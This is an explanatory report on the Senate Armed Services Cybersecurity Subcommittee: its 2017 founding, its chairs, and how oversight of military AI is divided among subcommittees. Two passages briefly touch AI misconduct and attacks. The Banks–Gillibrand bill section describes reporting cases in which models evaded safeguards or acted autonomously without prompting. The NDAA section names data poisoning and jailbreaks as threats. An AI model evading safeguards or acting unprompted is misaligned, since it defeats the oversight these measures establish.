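# The Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and its role in overseeing military AI

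## What the subcommittee is and why it was created in 2017

The Subcommittee on Cybersecurity is one of seven subcommittees of the United States Senate Committee on Armed Services, which oversees the Department of Defense. Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican who then chaired the full committee, created it in January 2017, two months after a presidential election in which Russian hackers had stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails. The subcommittee oversees the military's cyber forces and capabilities and drafts legislation on them. It has since also taken on oversight of military artificial intelligence, which it shares with the older Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities.

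### What a subcommittee can and cannot do

The Senate created the Armed Services Committee in 1947 by merging its committees on military and naval affairs, both founded in 1816. The committee has jurisdiction to oversee and legislate on subjects including the common defense, the Department of Defense, military research, service members' pay and, as a holdover, the upkeep of the Panama Canal.

Much of the subcommittee's influence comes from a legal requirement that Congress specifically authorize spending on weapons, research, military construction and operations before appropriating money for it. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Report on the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2018), Congress first required yearly authorization in 1959, for buying aircraft, missiles and ships. It extended the requirement to all defense research in 1963 and to the running costs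 of the armed forces in 1980. Congress now authorizes this spending each year through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), while separate appropriations acts supply the money. The NDAA also sets policy, and Congress uses it to create offices, order reports and restrict programs.

A subcommittee has modest powers of its own. The committee's rules let it meet, hold hearings, receive evidence and report to the full committee on matters the committee refers to it. Its chair picks witnesses after consulting the ranking member, the senior senator of the minority party on the panel. Members can question generals and civilian officials in public, or vote to close the hearing when testimony would expose secrets, as testimony on cyber operations often would. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Rules in the 115th Congress* (2017) explains that Senate rules give both committees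 and subcommittees the power of subpoena. However, the Armed Services Committee's own rules require a majority of the full committee to support a subpoena.

No subcommittee can pass a law, or even send a bill to the Senate floor. What it can do is write the first draft of its share of the NDAA, known as its mark. From there the text has some way to go:

1. The president sends Congress a budget request, and the committee and its subcommittees hold hearings on it.
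2. Each subcommittee drafts its mark and sends it to the full committee.
3. The full committee combines the marks, amends them and votes on the whole bill. A majority of its members must be physically present, and a majority of those present must agree.
4. The Senate debates the bill, may amend it again, and passes it.
5. The House of Representatives passes its own version, negotiators from the two chambers settle on a single text, and both chambers vote on that.
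6. The president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto.

The full committee, the Senate, the House or the negotiators can rewrite or drop anything a subcommittee puts in its mark. But the subcommittee writes the first draft, and its members have usually heard more of the evidence. For the fiscal 2016 bill, the full committee held 9 hearings on the budget request and the subcommittees held 17. The Cybersecurity Subcommittee joined this process in its first year, and the printed hearing record on the fiscal 2018 bill includes a volume on cybersecurity, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Hearing 115-448, Part 8*.

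### From a failed idea to a second attempt

In the 114th Congress (2015–2017), none of the committee's six subcommittees specialized in cyber, which was handled by the Emerging Threats Subcommittee. McCain talked during that term about creating a separate cyber subcommittee, but the committee did not create one, according to Morning Consult's *McCain Says Graham Will Head New Cybersecurity Subcommittee*.

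McCain returned to the idea on 12 December 2016, during the dispute over a CIA finding that Russia had interfered in the election to help Donald Trump. He told CNN that he would add a cyber subcommittee and hoped that Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican and close ally, would chair it (Bertuca, 2016, *McCain plans new Senate cyber subcommittee amid investigation into alleged Russian hacking*). The same day, he told National Public Radio that the panel would look into the Russian hacking but also into "the overall issue of cyber" (WOSU Public Media, 2016, *Sen. John McCain Weighs In On Threats To U.S. Posed By Russia*). He also recalled testimony from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the United States held an advantage over any adversary in every kind of conflict except cyber (Spokane Public Radio, 2016, *Sen. McCain Calls For Congress To Take Closer Look At Russian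 Hacking*).

NPR also asked him whether he wanted a select committee, a temporary panel that draws senators from several standing committees to work on one subject, like the one on Watergate. McCain more or less said no, agreeing with the party leaders that the existing committees should investigate and coordinate. Within a week he had changed his mind, and on 18 December he and Graham joined two Democrats, Chuck Schumer and Jack Reed, in asking the Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell, for a select committee.

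The four senators wanted the select committee to investigate the Russian interference, tell the public as much as secrecy allowed, propose laws and reorganizations to deal with cyberattacks in general, and then dissolve. They argued for a single committee because at least six Senate committees had a claim on some part of the subject, and important issues could be missed if each ran its own inquiry. In their letter, which Senator Jack Reed's office published as *Schumer, McCain, Reed, Graham Request Support For New Senate Select Committee*, they called cyber a challenge for which "the Congress's jurisdictional boundaries are an impediment."

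McConnell turned them down the next day. He told Kentucky Educational Television that the matter was serious "but it doesn't require a select committee," and that the Intelligence Committee could handle it in the ordinary way (Daly, 2016, *McConnell rejects push for select committee probe of Russian hacking*). On 3 January McCain conceded to reporters that a select committee was unlikely, though The Washington Times (2017) reported that he promised to keep asking. A day later he and Graham had fallen back on the existing committees. "If it doesn't work, we'll regroup," Graham said (Baragona, *McCain and Graham Backing Off Push For Select Committee on Russian Hacking*). A rival plan from Senator Cory Gardner of Colorado for a permanent select committee on cybersecurity also found little support.

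McCain announced the plan for the Cybersecurity Subcommittee six days before the letter came out, and had floated the idea well before the 2016 election, so the dates don't fit the idea that he settled for it after the refusal. The refusal probably made the new panel more important, since the Armed Services Committee now had to do whatever it could on its own.

### The hearing of 5 January and McCain's reasons

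McCain opened the new Congress with a full committee hearing on foreign cyber threats on 5 January 2017. The witnesses were James Clapper, the director of national intelligence; Marcel Lettre, the under secretary of defense for intelligence; and Admiral Michael Rogers, who led both the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, the military command that runs cyberspace operations. Most of the hearing was about Russia, but in his opening statement McCain also cited China's theft of more than 20 million background investigations from the government's personnel office, Iranian intrusions at banks and a dam near New York City, and North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures.

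He said in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Foreign Cyber Threats to the United States* (2017) that "our Nation has no policy and thus no strategy for cyber deterrence." Nobody had settled what counts as an act of war in cyberspace, or when an attack would merit a military response. He then asked whether Congress was as "stove-piped" on cyber as the executive branch, so that its oversight made the problem worse. Reed, the committee's ranking member, still preferred a select committee. "Failing that," he said, the Armed Services Committee should take on as much of the task as it could.

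McCain told reporters afterward that the new subcommittee would exist within "a couple of days," that Graham would lead it, and that it would take over cyber from the Emerging Threats Subcommittee. He said it was needed because cyber was "just too big an issue" and would "go on forever," and because the Obama administration had "reacted to every single attack in a different way." The committee would write legislation ordering the incoming administration to produce a policy and a strategy.

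The second reason was partly overstated. Lettre had testified that morning that the Pentagon had a published cyber strategy with three missions, which were to defend its own networks, give commanders cyber options, and defend the country against attacks of significant consequence. He also said that its cyber mission force had reached initial operating capability in the fall. The administration had just imposed sanctions on Russia as well. But the country had no rule, settled in advance, for which attacks would bring which response. The administration weighed each incident case by case, according to CyberScoop's *New cybersecurity subcommittee formed under Senate Armed Services*. There were arguments for this approach. Clapper declined to say whether hacking an election was an act of war, calling that "a very heavy policy call" for others to make, and he doubted that deterrence could work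 in cyberspace as it does with nuclear weapons. McCain himself acknowledged, in remarks broadcast on CNN's *Inside Politics* (2017), that officials feared escalation, but he thought this a poor excuse for doing nothing.

Sources disagree about the day McCain announced the subcommittee, but 5 January 2017 is better supported than 4 January. The earlier date comes from Jones Day's *Senate Armed Services Committee Creates New Cybersecurity Subcommittee* (2017), a law firm's note from that March. On the morning of Thursday the 5th, an Inside Defense preview of the hearing still treated the panel as something McCain was calling for. Federal Times' *McCain*, apparently an early version of a Defense News story on the hearing, reported that aides described the work as "ongoing." The fuller version, C4ISRNET's *McCain* (2017), reports that McCain told reporters after the hearing that the panel was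 coming within days and that cyber would move to it. Morning Consult also reports that he said this on Thursday.

### Who had the power to create it

McCain told reporters that Thursday, "It's up to me how many subcommittees we have," according to Morning Consult. Inside Defense had reported that morning that Senate Republican leaders would have to approve the panel. The two accounts cannot both be right. If McCain could create a subcommittee alone, later chairs can presumably merge or abolish one alone too.

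The committee's written rules do not support the claim about party leaders, and Inside Defense cited no rule for it. Neither the rules for the 114th Congress nor those printed in the Congressional Record as *Senate Committee on Armed Services Rules of Procedure* (2023) set a number of subcommittees or require anyone outside the committee to agree to a new one. They also do not explicitly give the chair that decision. Senate committees have some latitude over their own procedures and often follow unwritten customs. McCain's version is therefore more believable, though it describes practice rather than a written power.

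Party leaders did have a say over who could hold the chair, which may be where the confusion began. Graham already chaired two subcommittees on other committees, one on foreign aid spending and one on crime and terrorism. On 17 January he told reporters that he would have needed a waiver from Senate leaders to lead the cyber panel as well. "I don't want to give up another subcommittee," he said, according to C4ISRNET's *Graham won't chair cyber subpanel after all* (2017). McCain said instead that Graham had other responsibilities, "so we just decided to go with seniority." Graham ranked near the bottom of the committee, but that was also true in December, when McCain first named him, so the waiver seems to explain the change better. Graham also gave up the chair of the Personnel Subcommittee, which left him leading no Armed Services panel.

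The committee announced its subcommittee leaders on 18 January. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican two years into his first term, became chair of the new subcommittee, and Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, became ranking member. The National Law Review's *Senate Armed Services Committee Unveils Subcommittee Leaders, Budget White Paper* (2017) lists seven subcommittees, up from six. The Emerging Threats Subcommittee continued, with Joni Ernst of Iowa as chair. Gould (2017) wrote in *Rounds to chair Senate Armed Services cyber subcommittee* that the new panel would "oversee and legislate policies and programs" on the Defense Department's cyber forces and capabilities.

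CyberScoop described Rounds as having little relevant experience. But in May 2016 he had introduced a bill to make the administration decide when a cyberattack amounts to an act of war, the question that bothered McCain most. Rounds often compared malicious software to an incoming missile. He told Fox News that shooting down the missile is plainly defense, but that nobody had said when the military could destroy the software or the servers sending it. Rounds remained the panel's top Republican from then on.

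### The first open hearing

The subcommittee began with two classified briefings on cyber threats and how to deter them. The briefings covered a study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which found that for at least ten years the strongest adversaries' offensive cyber capabilities would probably far exceed the United States' ability to defend its critical infrastructure.

The subcommittee held its first open hearing in late April 2017, on what Senator Mike Rounds called cyber-enabled information operations, the use of hacking and online media to gather material and spread it for political effect. The witnesses were Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency; Michael Lumpkin, a former acting under secretary of defense for policy; Rand Waltzman of the RAND Corporation; and Clint Watts of the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Rounds said he did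 not want to reargue the 2016 election result. His opening remarks, which his office published in *Rounds Chairs First SASC Cyber Subcommittee Open Hearing*, focused on how cyberspace had given an old Soviet practice new reach, speed and precision, and on what the United States could do to deter it.

Those remarks do not mention artificial intelligence, and neither do the select committee letter, McCain's and Reed's opening statements on 5 January, McCain's comments to reporters that day, or the statements Rounds and Nelson made on their appointment. The senators founded the panel to deal with hacking and the lack of an agreed way to respond to it.

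## The chairs and ranking members since 2017

Only two senators have chaired the Cybersecurity Subcommittee. Mike Rounds has held the post since 2017, except from 2021 to 2025, when Democrats controlled the Senate and Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, held it. A third senator will take over in early 2027, because Democrats won back the Senate in November 2026 and Manchin is no longer a senator.

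### What a chair controls

The chair's most visible power is over the hearing schedule. A Senate committee's chair controls its hearing schedule and agenda, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), and the Armed Services Committee's rules give its subcommittee chairs a more limited version of this power. Under the rules printed in the Congressional Record (2025), a subcommittee chair sets hearing dates after consulting the ranking member, the full committee's chair and the other subcommittee chairs, partly to avoid scheduling conflicts. The ranking member can't veto the dates or witnesses, and has to persuade the chair to hold a hearing. The subcommittee must formally authorize each hearing, but the chair can usually get one on a chosen subject because the chair's party holds a majority of the seats, five of nine in the current Congress.

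The chair also controls the starting text of the subcommittee's mark. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that members debate and amend the chair's draft of legislation and funding recommendations. This gives the chair an advantage because adding or removing a provision takes a majority, and the ranking member starts one vote short. Most Senate subcommittees on defense debate their marks in closed session, so outsiders rarely see how much the two leaders bargained beforehand.

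The ranking member can question witnesses, offer amendments and suggest people to invite. Under Senate rules, the minority members are also entitled to call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing if most of them ask before it ends. The Congressional Research Service notes that senators seldom invoke this rule because the two parties usually settle the witness list informally.

The majority party fills the chairs, so the subcommittee's chair changes with the Senate majority. The party chooses through a mix of seniority, party rules and internal votes, with seniority historically counting most, according to Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a law firm's note from the day after the 2026 election. Senate rules also stop anyone from chairing more than one subcommittee of the same committee. The chair's powers do not depend on which party is in charge. The committee's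 2023 rules, which the Congressional Record printed under a Democratic majority, have the same wording on hearing dates and witnesses as the Republican committee's 2025 rules.

### Who has held the posts

| Congress | Years | Senate majority | Chair | Ranking member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th | 2017–2019 | Republican | Mike Rounds (R-SD) | Bill Nelson (D-FL) |
| 116th | 2019–2021 | Republican | Mike Rounds (R-SD) | Joe Manchin (D-WV) |
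| 117th | 2021–2023 | Democratic | Joe Manchin (D-WV) | Mike Rounds (R-SD) |
| 118th | 2023–2025 | Democratic | Joe Manchin (D-WV) | Mike Rounds (R-SD) |
| 119th | 2025–2027 | Republican | Mike Rounds (R-SD) | Jacky Rosen (D-NV) |

Both Democrats who gave up their party's senior post on the subcommittee did so because they left the Senate. Nelson lost his seat in November 2018 to Rick Scott, then Florida's Republican governor, who now sits on the Armed Services Committee. Manchin announced in November 2023 that he would not run again. He left the Democratic Party in May 2024 and registered as an independent, but kept the chair until his term ended in January 2025.

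### Rounds: cyber first, then AI

Rounds came to the subcommittee from state politics, where he had been a legislator and a two-term governor, according to the Associated Press' *Republican Mike Rounds wins reelection to U.S. Senate from South Dakota* (2026). His main credential in cybersecurity was his 2016 bill on cyberattacks as acts of war. Since 2017 he has had almost ten years to learn the subject, longer than any of the Democrats who served opposite him.

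Rounds's stated priorities have barely changed in that time: he wants the military to respond faster and be readier to attack. In *Rounds to Chair Armed Services Cybersecurity Subcommittee in 116th Congress*, published by his office, he described the panel's mission as strengthening the Defense Department's ability "to swiftly respond to cyberattacks." He also said its work had led to legislation improving the department's offensive and defensive cyber efforts, though he did not name the laws. In January 2021, he told South Dakota's public broadcaster that Russia had failed to manipulate the public in the 2018 elections because the United States had learned from 2016 and gone on the offensive (SDPB, *Rounds*, 2021). This is a chair's favorable account of a policy he supported, and the absence of successful meddling is hard to attribute to one cause. When he became chair again in 2025, DRG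 News (2025) quoted him as wanting the ability to conduct offensive cyber operations "when the situation dictates."

Senator Mike Rounds also has a local interest in the subject. His website promotes Dakota State University, in Madison, South Dakota, as a place to train the country's cyber workforce. On the same page, he commits to understanding and using AI for national security.

Much of his work on AI took place outside the subcommittee. In 2023 he joined the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group with fellow Republican Todd Young of Indiana and Democrats Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. Heinrich had served on the Cybersecurity Subcommittee in the 116th Congress. The group arranged off-the-record briefings for senators, including the first classified briefing for all senators devoted only to AI. It then held nine "AI Insight Forums" in the fall of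 2023, ending with one on national security on 6 December. The four senators released the resulting 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024, according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024).

The roadmap's largest spending figure was for non-defense AI research. It called for at least $32 billion a year for this work at agencies such as the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and NASA, according to Indiana University's *Federal Update* (2024). The roadmap also backed the CREATE AI Act, a bill that Rounds and Heinrich both sponsored to give researchers shared access to computing power and data. Other recommendations dealt with deepfakes and retraining workers.

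Young called the roadmap the most comprehensive set of bipartisan AI recommendations ever to come from the legislative branch, according to Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds release AI policy roadmap*. The recommendations were not binding. The four senators hoped only that the roadmap would "stimulate momentum" for legislation, and FedScoop noted at the time that Congress had yet to pass a broad AI law. The group probably mattered to Rounds because it gave him a say on AI that his subcommittee seat did not. He was in the minority in 2023 and 2024 and couldn't set the subcommittee's agenda.

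In the 119th Congress, Rounds also chairs the Banking Committee's subcommittee on securities, insurance and investments, which Senate rules allow because it belongs to a different committee. He devoted his first hearing there to AI in capital and insurance markets, according to his office's *Rounds Delivers Opening Remarks at Securities, Insurance and Investments Subcommittee Hearing*.

### The three Democrats

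Bill Nelson had served on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which gave him more background in the subject than Rounds had in 2017. His priorities were deterrence and accountability. "You can't just sit on your hands and do nothing," he told Florida Politics on his appointment. He argued that the United States could deter enemies only by making clear in advance how severe the consequences would be. He also promised that the subcommittee would hold the administration to account if it failed to respond adequately to a future attack. His aim on deterrence was nearly identical to Rounds's, but accountability had more potential for conflict because the administration was Donald Trump's.

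Manchin, another former governor, had more experience of running a defense panel than of cyber. He had chaired the Airland Subcommittee, which covers most Army and Air Force programs, in the 113th Congress (2013–2015), according to Ballotpedia's *US Senate Committee on Armed Services*. As chair of the Cybersecurity Subcommittee, he set its agenda when it turned to AI, so the hearings he chose indicate his priorities. One hearing, in May 2022, covered AI in cyberspace operations, according to *Rounds Delivers Opening Remarks at Cybersecurity Subcommittee Hearing* (Office of Senator Mike Rounds, 2022).

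Manchin also led the Senate's energy committee during those years, and his AI legislation came from that role. In July 2024 he and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced the Department of Energy AI Act to expand AI research and computing at the department's national laboratories. Some of those laboratories maintain the country's nuclear weapons, so the bill was relevant to defense, though it did not concern Cyber Command.

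Jacky Rosen is the only one of the four leaders to have worked as a computer programmer and systems analyst. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Reed, Wicker Announce SASC Subcommittee Assignments for 118th Congress* lists her as a member of the subcommittee under Manchin, and she first led the Democratic side at a hearing in March 2025. Her main concern there was the workforce. She said AI could now supplement many of the coding skills that Cyber Command's personnel rely on every day, so the government needed people with a different mix of skills.

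Her bills fit that background fairly well. Before becoming ranking member, she and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had proposed a civilian reserve of cybersecurity specialists whom the government could call up in a crisis. In February 2025 she and two Republicans, Jon Husted of Ohio and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which would keep the Chinese company's AI off federal devices. A month later, Rounds cited DeepSeek's progress as a reason for the United States to move faster.

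### How bipartisan is it?

Rounds welcomed Rosen at that March 2025 hearing by calling the panel "one of those subcommittees in which it is very bipartisan." The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), lists them as the only senators present. Their opening statements differ more in emphasis than in substance, and they could easily write a bill together from those positions. Rounds talked about offensive tools and the danger of falling behind China. Rosen agreed that AI could help service members take offensive action, but spent longer on ethics and security risks and warned that "we need to tread carefully."

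Other evidence also suggests bipartisan agreement. Rounds, Manchin and Rosen all wrote AI or cyber bills with members of the other party, and Nelson and Rounds wanted much the same thing in 2017. The public statements described here show no open dispute between a chair and a ranking member.

Still, the claim comes from a man who has led one side of the panel since it began, and the public record is a weak test of it. Senators decide on funding and legislation in the markup, which is usually closed. They have few reasons to disagree at a hearing on a shared concern such as Chinese hacking.

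The organization of the cyber forces is more divisive. In June 2026 Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat on the subcommittee, tried to amend the defense bill to create a separate Cyber Force within the Army Department. The full committee narrowly rejected her amendment, according to *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate* (Novelly, 2026). Republicans outnumber Democrats on that committee by 14 to 13, so a narrow defeat could mean a party-line vote or a split inside both parties. The vote is evidence of serious disagreement about cyber policy, but not of disagreement between Rounds and Rosen. "Very bipartisan" seems a fair description of how the leaders treat each other in public, though it is less certain how far it holds when they are dividing up the bill.

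### The change coming in 2027

Rounds won a third term on 3 November 2026, beating an independent, Brian Bengs. His party, the Republicans, lost nine seats to Democrats, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026), and Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate. Jack Reed, who led the full committee from 2021 until Republicans regained the majority in 2025, will lead it again.

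Rosen is the obvious candidate to chair the Cybersecurity Subcommittee. Each time the majority has changed hands since 2017, the ranking member has become chair: Manchin in 2021 and Rounds in 2025. But two cases are too few to establish a rule, and chairs also move between panels for other reasons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sen. Markwayne Mullin* reported that five of the committee's seven subcommittees got new chairs in 2023, although Democrats had kept the Senate. Gillibrand, who is senior to Rosen on the full committee and has been on the subcommittee since 2017, would also have a claim to the post if she wanted it.

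As of early December 2026, Democrats have not announced an appointment. Schumer named his leadership team on 3 December, but the list in the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026) covers only party posts. Elizabeth Warren, a member of the Armed Services Committee, will hold one of them, as chair of the Democratic Steering Committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Rules Governing Senate Committee and Subcommittee Assignment Procedures*, the steering committee recommends Democrats' committee assignments, and all Senate Democrats then vote on them.

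The committee usually names its subcommittee leaders a few weeks into a new Congress. It did so on 18 January 2017, 16 February 2021, 7 February 2023 and 24 January 2025, so an announcement in late January or the first half of February 2027 would be normal.

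## How responsibility for military AI is divided between two subcommittees

The Armed Services Committee publishes a short description of each subcommittee's jurisdiction, and none of the seven mentions artificial intelligence. Under these descriptions, the Cybersecurity Subcommittee covers AI that runs on military networks or supports cyber operations, while the Emerging Threats Subcommittee covers AI research and AI for intelligence work. When describing the annual defense bill, however, the committee has recently put most AI rules that apply across the Defense Department under cybersecurity.

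### The written jurisdictions

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittees* page describes the two panels this way:

| | Cybersecurity Subcommittee | Emerging Threats Subcommittee |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and programs | Cyber forces and capabilities | Science and technology; intelligence; special operations; homeland defense; counterterrorism; information and strategic operations; defense against weapons of mass destruction; security cooperation with other countries |
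| Budget accounts | Information technology research; cyber-related operational testing; research and procurement supporting cyber capabilities; combating cyber threats and attacks; cyber-related training and equipment | Army and Air Force research and procurement, with exceptions (probably an error) |
| Offices | Principal Advisor on Military Cyber Force Matters; principal cyber advisors of the military departments; chief information officers of the Defense Department and the military departments | Under secretaries for research and engineering and for intelligence; assistant secretaries for homeland defense and for special operations |
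| Commands and agencies | Cyber Command; the cyber capabilities of other parts of the department | Special Operations Command; Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA); National Security Agency (NSA); Defense Security Cooperation Agency; three other intelligence agencies |

The page is headed "118th Congress" and lists Reed as chair, so it describes the arrangement before January 2025. It may still be accurate, since the cyber entry has changed little. Inside Defense quoted the same responsibilities and budget accounts word for word when Nelson was ranking member.

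The Emerging Threats budget line is almost certainly a mistake. It repeats the Airland Subcommittee's line and excludes special operations and the "technology base" (early-stage research), the accounts one would expect this panel to have.

Even with the right budget line, the two subcommittees' jurisdictions would overlap. The Cybersecurity Subcommittee's budget accounts depend mostly on what the money is for, while the Emerging Threats Subcommittee's jurisdiction depends more on which office or agency does the work. When the committee moved cyber to the new subcommittee in 2017, it left science and technology with Emerging Threats. An AI project can easily have a cyber purpose and be run by a research agency, and so fall under both.

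### Who would oversee what

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for spreading the use of data and AI across the Defense Department, is the hardest office to place. Neither subcommittee's entry lists it. The office originally reported to the deputy secretary of defense, who is not listed in any subcommittee's entry either. In August 2025 the department moved it under the under secretary for research and engineering, which on paper gives the Emerging Threats Subcommittee the better claim to oversee it.

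The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, a summary of its bill, lists a limit on funds for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) under "Cybersecurity." The limit applied to Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. Before the limit could be lifted, the secretary of defense had to produce a framework for guiding investments and measuring progress.

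The committee's fiscal 2027 bill would also create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks, who would serve as both chief information officer and principal cyber advisor. That would give the Cybersecurity Subcommittee a more senior official to question about networks. The committee's description of the post does not mention the CDAO, so creating the post would not settle who oversees that office.

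AI tools for Cyber Command are much easier to assign to a subcommittee, because the Cybersecurity Subcommittee oversees both the command and research supporting cyber capabilities. But one officer can lead both Cyber Command and the NSA, which the Emerging Threats Subcommittee oversees. Lieutenant General William Hartman was acting head of both when he testified to the Cybersecurity Subcommittee on 9 April 2025, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). If the NSA built an AI tool that Cyber Command then used, both subcommittees could claim jurisdiction over it.

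Both subcommittees have jurisdiction over DARPA research on AI for cyber defense, because the Emerging Threats Subcommittee oversees the agency and the Cybersecurity Subcommittee oversees research money with a cyber purpose. It would be sensible for Emerging Threats to lead during research and for Cybersecurity to take over once Cyber Command wants to use the result. But the Cybersecurity Subcommittee has already become involved before that point, inviting DARPA to a closed session in March 2025 along with Cyber Command and the CDAO.

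Deploying commercial models on classified networks involves a third subcommittee. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department reached agreements in May 2026 with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use." The Cybersecurity Subcommittee has the best claim to oversee these deployments because it oversees the chief information officers.

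The Readiness and Management Support Subcommittee covers contracting and acquisition policy, and contract terms can matter as much as the network. The department left Anthropic out of the May agreements after a dispute over the company's restrictions on military use of its Claude models, particularly for surveillance and warfare. The Emerging Threats Subcommittee could claim jurisdiction wherever military intelligence agencies used the models.

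Autonomous weapons have even more possible overseers. The Airland and Seapower subcommittees cover most of the aircraft, vehicles and ships involved, and the Emerging Threats Subcommittee covers much of the research. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act Fiscal Year 2024 Executive Summary* (2023) follows that pattern:

- **Airland:** robotic combat vehicles and the Air Force's planned drone aircraft.
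- **Seapower:** uncrewed surface vessels.
- **Emerging Threats:** autonomous systems for seabed warfare, and research on loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking.

The Cybersecurity Subcommittee has the weakest written claim to jurisdiction of the four subcommittees. But the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the fiscal 2027 bill lists the main provision on autonomous weapons under "Cybersecurity, Data, & Artificial Intelligence," probably because the review process it describes would also cover AI capabilities in general. The provision would write the Defense Department's review process for these weapons into law, with standards for human judgment, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central collection of incident reports. The bill would also allow the department to set up a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, which no current jurisdiction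 entry clearly covers.

### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that could fall under any of three subcommittees. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, which is probably only a few firms. Vincent reports that four leading AI companies signed Pentagon contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million each.

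The secretary of defense would have 180 days to issue the reporting rules. Companies would have to disclose their security measures and who has access to their model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. They would also report past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took autonomous actions that nobody had prompted. The bill sets three deadlines:

- 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights.
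- Seven days to report a vulnerability or worrying model behavior, once the company finds that it is material.
- At least every 90 days, a certification that the company's earlier information is still accurate and complete.

The Readiness Subcommittee could claim jurisdiction over the bill, which regulates contractors. The Emerging Threats Subcommittee could claim the counterintelligence part, through the under secretary for intelligence, and the Cybersecurity Subcommittee could claim the protection of the department's systems. The sponsors also explained the bill differently. Banks emphasized insider threats and adversaries trying to steal technology, while Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place."

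The Cybersecurity Subcommittee probably has the best claim of the three, since the committee put similar AI security requirements under cybersecurity in the fiscal 2026 bill. The choice of subcommittee may not matter much, because both sponsors sit on the full committee and could offer the text as an amendment to a future NDAA either way.

### Where AI provisions go in the defense bill

The committee's summaries of its defense bills are the best public evidence of how it assigns AI provisions to subcommittees. The fiscal 2024 summary groups provisions by subcommittee. Later summaries group them by theme, although some headings match the subcommittees' names. The table counts items that mention AI or the CDAO's chief.

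| Fiscal year and version | Cybersecurity heading | Emerging Threats heading | Separate AI heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, committee bill | 2 | 0 | No such heading |
| 2025, committee bill | 1 | No such heading | 8 |
| 2025, final law | 1 | No such heading | 8 |
| 2026, committee bill | 5 | 0 | No such heading |
| 2026, final law | 5 | 0 | No such heading |
| 2027, committee bill | 4 | 2 | No such heading |

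In the three committee bills with both headings, 11 AI items appear under Cybersecurity and two under Emerging Threats. The gap is real, but the count is rough because the summaries include only selected provisions and, outside the fiscal 2024 bill, a heading does not prove which subcommittee wrote the text. The count also excludes items on autonomy and advanced computing that don't use the words "artificial intelligence." Including them would raise the Emerging Threats total for fiscal 2024.

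One of the two fiscal 2024 items under the Cybersecurity Subcommittee was a prize competition for technology to detect and watermark AI-generated content. The other called for AI tools to track the themes and language of information campaigns and the networks spreading disinformation. The written jurisdictions assign information operations to the Emerging Threats Subcommittee, but the Cybersecurity Subcommittee had been interested in them since its first open hearing.

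For fiscal 2025, the committee gave AI its own heading. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act Fiscal Year 2025 Executive Summary* (2024) lists eight items under it, ranging from software for depots and shipyards to new duties for the CDAO's governing council. The committee's *Summary of the Fiscal Year 2025 National Defense Authorization Act*, which covers the final law, keeps six of them and adds a study of a possible center of excellence for AI-enabled weapons and a program to expand computing infrastructure. The only AI item under "Cybersecurity" in either summary is an initiative to make AI systems easier for people to use, which has no obvious connection to cybersecurity, so it would be a mistake to read too much into any one heading.

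The fiscal 2026 bill shows what can happen to these provisions after the committee finishes with them. Three are worth following into the final law:

1. **Assessing AI models.** The committee proposed a team drawn from different parts of the department to oversee its AI models and build a standard way of assessing them. This survived as section 1533. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the team's framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles for AI.
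2. **Securing AI systems.** The committee wanted a cybersecurity and physical security framework for the AI that the department buys. Section 1513 requires one for procurement. Section 1512 goes further, with a security policy for all AI the department uses. The policy must deal with threats such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards.
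3. **AI tools for Cyber Command.** The committee would have required the command to write a roadmap for working with companies and universities on AI-enabled cyber tools. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the final law no longer lists it. Section 1542 is more modest, adding a review of AI investments to existing annual assessments of Cyber Command's control over its budget.

Congress dropped the provision most clearly within the Cybersecurity Subcommittee's written jurisdiction. The more general AI provisions did better, and Congress added one creating a steering committee to study where AI is heading and plan how the department should adopt it. The law's cyberspace title now has a subtitle on AI, and the committee's heading changed from "Cybersecurity" to "Cybersecurity, Data, & Artificial Intelligence."

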